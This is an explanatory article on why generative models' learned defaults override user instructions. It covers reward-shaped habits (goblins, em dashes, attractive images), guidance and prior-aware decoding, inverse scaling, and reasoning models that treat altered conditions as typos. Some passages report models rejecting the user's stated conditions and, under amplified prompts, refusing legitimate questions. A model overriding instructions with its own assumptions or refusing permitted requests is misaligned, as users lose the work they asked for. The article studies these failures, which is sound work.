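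OpenAI's account doesn't show how well the ban worked. A simple test would be to run the same tasks with and without the ban and count the mentions of creatures, since the account includes a command that starts Codex without it. Until those counts exist, the goblins are good evidence that a reward taught a default, but not that the default overrode instructions, because most users who saw a goblin mentioned had never asked the model to avoid them.

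The evidence that correcting the training works is also incomplete. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it removed the prompt that had produced most of them and left the model's training unchanged. A later model trained without the reward or the affected data would be a better test, but OpenAI gives no figures for such a model.

### Requests for ugly pictures

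Developers can also train image generators with reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model that predicts which pictures people would prefer. Most people prefer sharp, bright, attractive images. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the user wants the opposite, perhaps for satire or experimental art.

The test started with 300 ordinary captions. A language model rewrote each one to call for a few normally undesirable qualities, such as blur, clashing colours or poor lighting. Each generator produced one image from the original caption and one from the altered version. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, was then used to pick the image that better matched the altered prompt. In a check on 40 images, its choices matched people's 92% of the time, excluding ties.

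The researchers also used several reward models to score both pictures against the altered prompt and see which scored higher. These included CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on people's preferences.

| Model | How often it scored the better match higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
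| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the more attractive picture even though the prompt described the other one. The prompts can't have been too hard to understand, since BLIP and CLIP did well. But the bias varies a lot between reward models, and PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model used for comparison.

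A narrower test of emotions gave a similar result. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, aiming to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

### From the reward to the generator

A biased reward matters only if it changes what a generator produces. Guo and colleagues compared several generators with versions trained further for visual appeal. The middle column below shows how often Qwen3-VL judged the picture from the altered prompt to be the better match, with ties counted as failures. The last column shows how far the HPSv3 score fell from the ordinary picture to the altered one. HPSv3 received the original caption, so a large fall means the generator did make the picture less conventionally attractive.

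| Generator | Altered picture was the better match | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev with further reward training) | 36.3% | 1.1 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (aesthetic variant of SDXL) | 58.0% | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 5.2 |
| The same model trained on PickScore | 68.7% | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 9.4 |

DanceFlux gives the clearest evidence that rewards can cause overrides, because it comes directly from Flux Dev. It was trained with rewards for general appeal (HPSv2.1) and for matching the prompt (CLIP). After this training, a request for ugliness changed its pictures less than before. A model trained on PickScore also kept its pictures more attractive, but the small drop in its success rate could be due to chance.

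The researchers then gave DanceFlux the altered prompt and an unattractive picture by Nano Banana to start from. DanceFlux made the picture more attractive, raising its HPSv3 score by 3.1 points. Flux Krea, a related model trained to one team's particular taste, raised it by 2.2. An example of the right answer had helped most models in the clock experiment, but the unattractive picture did not stop DanceFlux from moving back towards its default.

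Nano Banana's 99% result shows that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still produce ugly ones on request. Google hasn't published enough about the model's training to determine whether the difference comes from a better reward or a better ability to interpret prompts.

### The em dash

Many users came to see the em dash as a sign of machine-written text, and some told ChatGPT to stop using it. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, chatbots kept producing em dashes even when users told them not to in the prompt.

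On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, the standing requests it applies to every conversation (Digital Trends, 2025). In its own statement, which heise online also reports, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT was now "better" at avoiding em dashes when custom instructions told it to. Neither statement included measurements. ChatGPT's default use of em dashes did not change for other users.

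A later test used the models directly, without ChatGPT or its custom instructions. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had language models write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. One version of the prompt gave no style instructions. Another banned markdown, the code for headings, lists and bold text. The strictest banned em dashes as well.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no ban | Markdown banned | Em dashes banned too | Share remaining |
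|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 only partly followed a clear, easy instruction not to use em dashes. In essays of about 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used half as many em dashes under the ban as without it. Its rate without the ban was within the range for human writers, since eight published essays averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words and one reached 17.1.

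GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both used no em dashes under the ban. Claude Opus 4.6 had used many without it, but GPT-5.4 had used few, so GPT-5.4's result is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had made its models better at following the ban.

The origin of the em dash habit is less certain than that of the goblins. Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes as dividers from training text full of markdown, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words before post-training and none afterwards. This suggests that post-training can remove a weak habit, though four dashes are very little evidence. Testing directly whether it can also strengthen one would require the pretrained versions of models such as GPT-4.1, which are not public. The habit may also have come from human raters preferring prose that sounded educated.

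### Model habits in public text

The habit may already be spreading to published documents. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in em dashes in medRxiv preprints, which are medical papers posted before peer review, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a rise in em dashes in US Congress press releases between 2021 and 2025. The timing suggests that people were using language models to write, although some may have picked up the habit from reading. If developers train on such documents, a habit that came from post-training will also be in the next model's pretraining data.

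Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a comparable loop for images. Polished images fill people's feeds, viewers come to see that look as normal, and their preferences then shape the next reward model. They did not measure this loop. It would be harder to break than the one at OpenAI, because OpenAI controlled both the reward and the fine-tuning data.

### Written bans and changes to training

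A written instruction is the faster remedy because it needs no retraining, so OpenAI could still use one for GPT-5.5. It can also apply to a single user or product. But it works only if the model follows it over its default, and the wording can affect whether it does. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different wordings of the rules that software projects give to coding agents. Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions and 64.2% of conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions, while Qwen3-Coder-Next followed fewer than 1.5% of the rules in any wording.

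The Codex rule was a conditional prohibition that named the creatures it was meant to keep the model from mentioning. A direct instruction to use plain, literal language might have worked better, and it would have avoided the priming that Rana found when a ban put the forbidden word into the prompt.

Some methods strengthen an instruction during generation, for example by amplifying a system prompt. For images, Guo and colleagues used negative guidance, which steers the picture away from a list of unwanted qualities. If the list contains qualities such as "sharp" and "beautiful", the generator produces an uglier picture. This sometimes worked better than Nano Banana, but the list and settings needed careful tuning.

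Changing the training data or the reward means that users don't each have to write an instruction banning the unwanted behavior. But developers have to find the cause first, and by then the next model may already be in training. Filtering the data can also remove too much. If OpenAI had deleted every mention of frogs, most of the deleted mentions would have been legitimate.

The right change also depends on whether people want the default. Few users want unprompted goblins, so developers can remove them. But most people who ask for a picture probably want an attractive one, and weakening that default would make ordinary results worse. Image generators instead need training that rewards matching the prompt even when it asks for something ugly. Existing rewards for following prompts don't necessarily teach this. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained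 on GenEval, a benchmark for following prompts, had a success rate of 72.3%, compared with 70.7% for the original.

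## Instruction and prior as competing probabilities

Whether an instruction changes an output depends on how strongly the model favours its default and how strongly the instruction points to the alternative. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two. It explains how an instruction can have a large effect on a model and still leave most outputs at the default. It also suggests ways to give the instruction more weight during generation.

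### Odds of 740 to 1

Let x₁ be a picture of a watch at 2:35, x₂ the same picture at 10:10, and c the part of the prompt that asks for 2:35. Bayes' rule gives

p(x₁ | c) / p(x₂ | c) = [p(x₁) / p(x₂)] × [p(c | x₁) / p(c | x₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of the requested picture against the default once the prompt names the time. They equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better "2:35" fits the requested picture than the default.

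Suppose the prior probability of 10:10 is 0.74, the share of dials showing that time in Cazzaniga's test when the prompt left the time open. Suppose also that the prior probability of 2:35 is 0.001, an invented figure. The odds of 10:10 against 2:35 are then 740 to 1. If an instruction to show 2:35 has a likelihood ratio of 100, it reduces those odds to 7.4 to 1. If all other times are ignored, the probability of 2:35 is now 1 / (1 + 7.4), or about 12%, so about seven pictures in eight still show 10:10.

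A model that had learned perfectly from accurate captions would not have this problem. No caption would give the time as 2:35 for a watch showing 10:10, so the likelihood ratio would be infinite and the prior wouldn't matter. A real model has to estimate the ratio from its training data, and the estimate may be far too low if few captions mention the time.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators commonly use a technique that raises the likelihood ratio to a power. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it as a replacement for an older method that needed a separate image classifier. During training, they removed the label from a random share of the examples, such as 10%, so that one network learned to denoise pictures both with and without a description. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the software combines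 them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prediction. A higher value exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their strength of 1 is w = 2 here.)

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, set out the usual interpretation, which is that guidance samples from

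p(x) × p(c | x)^w

up to a constant. The exponent applies to the likelihood and leaves the prior alone. With w = 2, the likelihood ratio of 100 becomes 10,000, the odds become 10,000 to 740 in favour of 2:35, and the requested picture rises from 12% to about 93%. A strength of 1.43 would make the two pictures equally likely. But if the model had learned no link between "2:35" and the position of the hands, the ratio would be 1, and no amount of guidance would change it.

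This interpretation is only approximate. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that standard samplers with guidance do not, in general, produce the distribution in the formula, because the guided distributions at successive noise levels aren't stages of a single noising process. In one of their examples with only bell curves, the formula gives a variance of 0.33 at w = 5, while two common samplers give 0.22 and 0.06. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a similar mismatch in diffusion models that fill in masked symbols. The 93% therefore illustrates the formula and is not a prediction for a real generator.

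Guidance also has drawbacks, which Ho and Salimans measured on a model that generates pictures of objects from a list of categories. The table gives their results for pictures 128 pixels wide, made in 256 steps. The Inception score rises when a classifier can recognise the pictures confidently. The Fréchet distance compares the whole set of pictures with real photographs, and a lower value is better.

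| Guidance strength w | Inception score | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5.0 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but less varied, and strong guidance produced saturated colours. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) reports the same two drawbacks.

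Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain the loss of variety with a simplified mathematical model, then check its predictions on large image generators. Guidance magnifies distinctive features and also concentrates the outputs around the picture the model would produce if its starting noise were zero. This concentration has a limit, but strong guidance could still replace one default with another, so that every watch shows 2:35 and otherwise looks much the same.

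### Ciphers and likely sentences

Language models show a similar tension even in tasks with only one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that next-word prediction would bias a model towards probable text whenever its answer was uncertain. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included simple ciphers. One was rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so decoding it needs no judgement about which sentences are plausible.

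The researchers encoded 100 sentences from a news service, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and a third version that also had its words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

In a further test of the errors, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in "a bridge of their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "a bridge of their own". Both models produced the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. It is less clear that GPT-4 could decode the altered sentences, since it also failed on about half of the ordinary ones. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) report a clearer example from a later experiment in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, where Llama 3 decoded every letter of "infidel"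 correctly and then wrote "infield" as its answer.

When a model is worse at a task, its estimate of the likelihood is less informative, so the prior should matter more. GPT-4's results on two ciphers are consistent with this. Its answers differed from the correct text by an average of 3.4 single-character edits on rot-13, and 68.4 on a less common cipher that shifts letters by 10 places. Some of its answers on the less common cipher were famous quotations unrelated to the input.

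Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same function, because applying it twice restores the original text. GPT-4 nevertheless scored 51% when decoding into ordinary English and 21% when encoding into cipher text. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input, though they acknowledge that people usually describe the two procedures differently and that one may be harder to carry out.

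Some errors don't fit this account because the wrong word is rarer than the correct one. When decoding a cipher with a shift of two places, GPT-4 gave "decryption" instead of "decision". The prompt was about ciphers, and its vocabulary apparently influenced the answer.

McCoy and colleagues argue that a language model, because it is trained to predict text, should behave somewhat as if it calculated a prior and a likelihood, whether or not it actually does.

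Training a model to reason reduces the effect, but an early reasoning model still showed it. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. On acronyms, it scored almost 100% whether it had to join the first letters of the words (a common task) or the second letters (a rare one), but the rare task took far more tokens. All these models are now old, so current models may score much higher.

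### Subtracting the prompt without its instruction

If the default is what a model produces without the instruction, software can estimate it during generation and subtract some of its influence. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, start from the idea that a language model behaves like a product of experts, meaning several probability distributions multiplied together. They use two:

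p(model) ∝ p(whole prompt)^g × p(local pattern)^(1 − g)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and g is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a prompt asks for the alphabet without the letter D, and the text so far is "A B C". The distribution based on the whole prompt favours E, while the distribution based on the local pattern favours D. If g is small, the model will probably write D.

Prior-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the full prompt and once with the instruction removed. It combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities:

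L = L(full) + α × (L(full) − L(without instruction))

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this is the text equivalent of guidance, with w = 1 + α. In the alphabet example, D scores well in both runs, but E scores better with the instruction than without it. The adjustment therefore raises E relative to D.

Comparing the full prompt with one that lacks only the instruction isolates the instruction's effect better than ordinary image guidance, which usually compares the full prompt with an empty one. Ordinary guidance therefore amplifies "studio photograph of a watch" along with "2:35". If the first phrase suggests an advertisement, guidance could also strengthen the link to 10:10.

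Douglas and colleagues tested 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, on four kinds of task. These are the averages of the individual results:

| Task | Correct, ordinary decoding | Correct, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a text that contains a stray command, without obeying the command | 69% | 80% |
| End an alternating sequence unexpectedly | 8% | 23% |
| Answer after a word or symbol has been redefined | 57% | 73% |
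| Write a common sequence with a change | 21% | 38% |

Accuracy rose in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The paper reports an average gain of 30 percentage points, but averaging the individual results gives about 15.

In two of the three exceptions, the instruction already had an unusually large effect. Douglas and colleagues measured how much removing it changed the next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). For the alternating sequence, the average was 0.16, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, and amplification lowered its accuracy from 28.5% to 24.4%. A model that already responds strongly to an instruction may have little to gain from amplification. But the measure is only a rough guide, since the average on the task with the stray command was 0.78 and accuracy still rose.

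### Turning up a system prompt

Post-training makes chatbots knowledgeable and helpful by default, and this default can be hard to override. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) describes a model that was told to play a six-year-old but correctly gave the melting point of iron when asked. The paper's method, system prompt strength, uses the same calculation as prior-aware decoding. It compares the model's predictions under the developer's system prompt with those under a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and amplifies the difference by α.

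They tested five open-weight models on five benchmarks. The results below come from two of the models.

| Test | Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows rules on format and length | Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 80% | 77% |
| Maths accuracy when told to act as a weak student (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5-14B | 91% | 32% | 11% |
| Maths accuracy when told to act as a strong student | Qwen-2.5-14B | 93% | 90% | 76% |
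| Refuses questions outside its assigned subject | Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 61% | 81% |
| Answers questions within its assigned subject | Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 73% | 44% |

Of the five models, Llama improved the most on format and length. The average gain at α = 1 was about 3 points, and all five models did worse at α = 2 than at α = 1. The higher setting did, however, help with simulating a weak student. Dong and colleagues conclude that the best α is higher when the request conflicts more with the assistant's usual behaviour.

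Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. To make the request as likely as the default, the strength has to reach

w = ln(prior odds against the request) / ln(likelihood ratio)

With a likelihood ratio of 100, odds of 740 to 1 require a strength of 1.43, and odds of 10,000 to 1 require a strength of 2. Dong and colleagues judged the amount of conflict by the type of task, so their results support the direction of this relationship but don't test the formula.

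As the last two rows of the table show, at α = 2 Llama refused most off-topic questions but also more than half of the questions it should have answered. With the default prompt replaced by one describing the unwanted behaviour (answering everything regardless of role), Llama at α = 3 refused 63% of off-topic questions and still answered 96% of legitimate ones. However, it refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to disguise their subject, compared with 30% when using the default prompt at α = 2.

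### Changing the prompt partway through a picture

Guidance and the two text methods all strengthen the instruction. Another approach temporarily changes the request to one that doesn't conflict with a strong default. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach for prompts whose parts conflict only because of the model's learned associations. For example, a butterfly can sit in a beehive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers and often draws the butterfly on a flower.

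Diffusion models settle the layout of a picture in the early steps and add detail later. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. The early steps produced a night scene with a moon, and the later steps could not undo it. The researchers then started with a prompt for a dog and a bird, which the model placed in daylight, and switched to the wolf and bat once the layout was set. The final picture showed a wolf and a bat at midday.

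A language model writes these temporary "proxy prompts" and chooses when to switch. In an example from the supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, the target is a coin floating on water, so the generator starts with a floating leaf and receives the real prompt at step 4. The choice of substitute matters. When the researchers used a rat in place of the bat, the early layout had no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

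Huberman and colleagues used GPT-4o to score how well pictures matched their prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100. The method raised the generator FLUX.1 dev's score from 44 to 62 on 100 difficult prompts, and from 57 to 66 on 40 prompts written to contain such conflicts. Pictures for ordinary prompts scored 93 with or without the method. In a separate study, 61 participants preferred the method's pictures to FLUX's for accuracy in 81% of comparisons.

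Of the failures the researchers analysed, 63% came from a poor choice of proxy and 33% from the generator's limits. Those limits include difficulty with exact quantities and orientations, so the method would probably do little to help the generator draw the hands of a clock correctly.

The odds calculation treats the finished picture as a single choice, and the success of proxy prompts shows that this is a simplification. In a diffusion model, the odds change as the picture forms. A prompt strong enough to produce daylight at the start may fail if it is introduced a few steps later.

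### Why more weight can do harm

A prior contains useful information as well as unwanted biases. It makes a generated watch look like a watch and a generated sentence read like English. Raising the likelihood to a high power reduces the influence of the whole prior, including the useful information.

Add a third outcome to the watch example, a distorted picture whose exaggerated hands point unmistakably to 2:35. Its prior probability is only one in a million, but the words "2:35" fit it 1,000 times as well as they fit the 10:10 picture. The formula for guidance then gives these shares:

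| Strength w | Normal watch at 10:10 | Normal watch at 2:35 | Distorted watch at 2:35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 9% | 91% |

A score based only on the time shown would keep improving, while good pictures of the requested time would become more common at first and then rare. The numbers are invented, but Ho and Salimans found a similar pattern, in which pictures became easier to recognise as the set as a whole became less like real photographs.

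Douglas and colleagues point out that increasing α also amplifies random error in the logits, as well as any differences between the prompts with and without the instruction that are unrelated to the default. Llama may have refused legitimate questions because the contrast amplified a general tendency to refuse along with the intended restriction.

An instruction's likelihood ratio can favour the wrong output. In Rana's experiment, some bans made the forbidden word more probable. If a ban doubles the odds of a word, doubling the ban's strength would quadruple the original odds. A developer should check which way an instruction moves the output before strengthening it.

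### Testing the account

The Bayesian account makes three predictions beyond the weak claim that common outputs are more likely. When a model makes an error, its output should be both common and close to the correct answer, as when GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl". Unfamiliar ciphers should produce answers less connected to the input, and requests further from the default should need more amplification. The evidence supports all three predictions, at least roughly.

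Models that comply despite strong defaults, such as Seedream 5 Pro in the clock experiment, are a harder test. The account can explain Seedream's compliance with a very high likelihood ratio. With its 89% default and a prior of 0.001 for the requested time, a 95% success rate would require a ratio of about 17,000. Flux.2 Max, which kept drawing 10:10, must have a low ratio. But these ratios come from the results they are supposed to explain, and some ratio will always fit because Bayes' rule is true of any consistent set of probabilities.

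The account is testable if it requires an instruction to multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the default. Suppose a generator's odds against showing 2:35 are 740 to 1 in an advertisement but only 50 to 1 in a snapshot of a station clock. If adding "2:35" to the prompt multiplies the odds in its favor by 100 in both settings, the generator should show 2:35 in about 12% of the advertisements and 67% of the snapshots, counting only pictures that show either 2:35 or the default time. If the factor is 100 in the snapshots but only 5 in the advertisements, the stronger default also weakens the instruction's effect, and the simple calculation fails. Neither Douglas and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues ran such a test. It would be easiest with a language model, where researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from thousands of pictures.

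## Familiar phrases and familiar problems in language models

Larger language models have usually memorised more sayings and famous puzzles than smaller ones, but they are also usually better at following instructions. When an instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase, either strength could determine the output. Longer reasoning might help a model notice that a puzzle's conditions have been altered, or it might lead the model back to the memorised solution. Experiments since 2022 have found effects in both directions.

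### Sayings with a new ending

McKenzie and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling* contest covered models with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. In two of its winning tasks, the instruction conflicts with familiar text. Memo Trap, with 936 items, asks for well-known sayings with a different ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Resisting Correction, with 7,344 items, shows the model two correctly copied sentences, then asks it to copy a sentence containing an error such as "prios".

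Each item has two possible continuations, such as "heavy" and "fonder". A model gets the item right if it assigns the higher probability to the requested one, so guessing would score 50%.

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most model families. In two families, OPT and PaLM, it rose slightly at some sizes, but both started above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. Accuracy on Resisting Correction also tended to fall with size. It fell more steeply in two families that developers had trained further using human ratings, although that training was meant to make the models better at following instructions.

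McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. But a small model can also do well on Memo Trap because it never memorised the saying. It then has no strong default to overcome, and the word "heavy" is already in the prompt, so its success is weak evidence of how well it follows instructions. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring is flawed, because a model could write "fonder" and still go on to end the quote with "heavy".

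### Curves that turn upward

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports how the PaLM family performed on the contest's winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original results. With that model included, accuracy kept falling as models grew on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout.

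Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In one contest question, the model must choose what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog, so it picks "dog" and does worse than chance. A larger model can also handle the "not". They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

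Memo Trap and Resisting Correction were among the six tasks with a U-shaped curve, but the largest model still did poorly on both. On Resisting Correction, it did about as well as the smallest model, or worse. On Memo Trap, accuracy rose only slightly and stayed below 50%. GPT-4 also scored low on Memo Trap, which is another reason not to assume that a rise in one model family will continue in others.

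Changing the prompt sometimes helped more than changing the model. Performance kept declining with model size on four tasks, including Redefine, in which the model must treat π as 462 and then give its first digit. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on Redefine stayed flat as model size increased, and the largest model improved on all four tasks. When the example also included written reasoning, PaLM models with at least eight billion parameters did better on Memo Trap, though the largest did slightly worse than the next largest.

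### Labels with their meanings swapped

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) reports that larger models were better at setting aside what they had learned in training. The researchers put example film reviews in the prompt with their labels flipped, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They then asked the model to label a new review and scored its answer against the review's true sentiment, so a low score meant the model had followed the examples.

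As the share of flipped labels grew, small models' scores barely changed, while large models' scores fell well below chance. OpenAI's Codex model code-davinci-002 dropped from 90% to 22.5%. On a two-label task, a score of 22.5% would mean that the model gave the swapped label 77.5% of the time.

This result seems to contradict Memo Trap, but the two tests differ in how strongly they support the unusual answer. A Memo Trap item makes its request once, and the request conflicts with a sentence the model may have seen word for word many times. The flipped-label prompts repeat the new pattern across many examples, and the review itself is unfamiliar. In terms of Bayes' rule, a larger model may have both higher prior odds against the request and a higher likelihood ratio in its favour. Which grows faster with model size could depend on the task.

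Fine-tuning on instructions also had mixed effects here, making PaLM better at learning new labels but worse at giving up a word's usual meaning. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions, beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6%. When every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell to 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

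### Rabbits that never breed

The question came up again with reasoning models, because they can discuss an odd condition before answering. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, a test made of 164 altered versions of well-known problems. Of these, 84 are mathematical, with 34 drawn from AIME, an American competition for school students, and 50 from MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. GPT-4o-mini generated 1,100 altered versions, and a second model and a human annotator removed those that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original. The other 80 items are puzzles built around ten ideas.

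One altered problem is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it is mature, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence. A model without long reasoning gave the right answer.

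Many of the other puzzles are just as simple once the reader notices the change. In one, the reader must measure three gallons with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. In another, the reader must find the heavier coin among 12 that are described as identical.

Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the reasoning, which they call contamination by the familiar solution:

- Interpretation overload: the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them partway through.
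- Input distrust: the model assumes a typing error, a bad translation or some other mistake in the question. One model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- Partial instruction attention: the model works from only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

The model often writes the condition down before rejecting it in cases of overload and distrust, but in cases of partial attention it may never have registered the rest of the instructions. Some distrust is reasonable, but "permanently infertile" is hard to read as a typing error.

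### Measuring the return to the old solution

To measure contamination, Jang and colleagues split the model's reasoning into paragraphs and turned each one into an embedding. They did the same with two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered version. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

contamination ratio = (1/n) × Σ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_original) > cos(rᵢ, r_altered)]

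Here n is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is the embedding of paragraph i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 45%.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In reasoning that led to a wrong answer, contamination also increased as the text went on. Neither result shows that contaminated paragraphs cause the error, because a model that has already started solving the wrong problem will keep writing paragraphs that resemble that problem's solution.

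The second measure, p-pass@1, is meant to set aside cases where the model never took in the altered condition. Let cₖ be 1 if answer k is correct, and sₖ be 1 if the reasoning shows that the model understood the conditions. Then

p-pass@1 = Σ cₖsₖ / Σ sₖ

with a value of 0 if no answer passes the check for understanding. Suppose a model answers 16 times. It understands the conditions in 12 attempts and gets six of those right, and it also gets one of the other four right. Its ordinary accuracy is 7/16, or 44%, and its p-pass@1 is 6/12, or 50%.

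The check for understanding may inflate the scores of models that don't reason at length. GPT-4o-mini reads the first 15 paragraphs of a response and decides whether any part resembles the reference solution. Those paragraphs may contain a brief model's complete answer, so a correct solution passes easily and a wrong one is more likely to be excluded from the calculation. For a reasoning model, they contain only the opening. It is therefore important to look at ordinary accuracy as well.

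### Did reasoning make the models worse?

On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a p-pass@1 of 49.2 ± 6.8%, compared with 59.1 ± 7.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These ranges overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that reasoning hurt performance. The gap in ordinary accuracy was only about three points, and QwQ-32B did better than the base model on the puzzles.

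The table gives ordinary accuracy, in percent, for five pairs. Three of them are single models with reasoning switched off and on.

| Models compared | Altered AIME, without long reasoning | Altered AIME, with it | Puzzles, without long reasoning | Puzzles, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 45.8 ± 7.2 | 42.5 ± 6.6 | 30.2 ± 3.5 | 38.4 ± 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6 ± 7.7 | 39.7 ± 7.8 | 54.0 ± 3.8 | 50.6 ± 4.3 |
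| Qwen3-235B, off and on | 42.7 ± 7.3 | 20.8 ± 5.1 | 64.5 ± 3.7 | 38.0 ± 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 50.7 ± 7.7 | 46.7 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 4.0 | 52.8 ± 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 52.2 ± 7.2 | 46.1 ± 7.3 | 65.9 ± 4.3 | 65.6 ± 4.3 |

Qwen3-235B provides much stronger evidence than QwQ-32B. Switching on its reasoning halved its accuracy on the altered AIME problems and lowered its puzzle score by more than 26 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's puzzle score fell by 20 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall, so long reasoning does not necessarily cause such losses.

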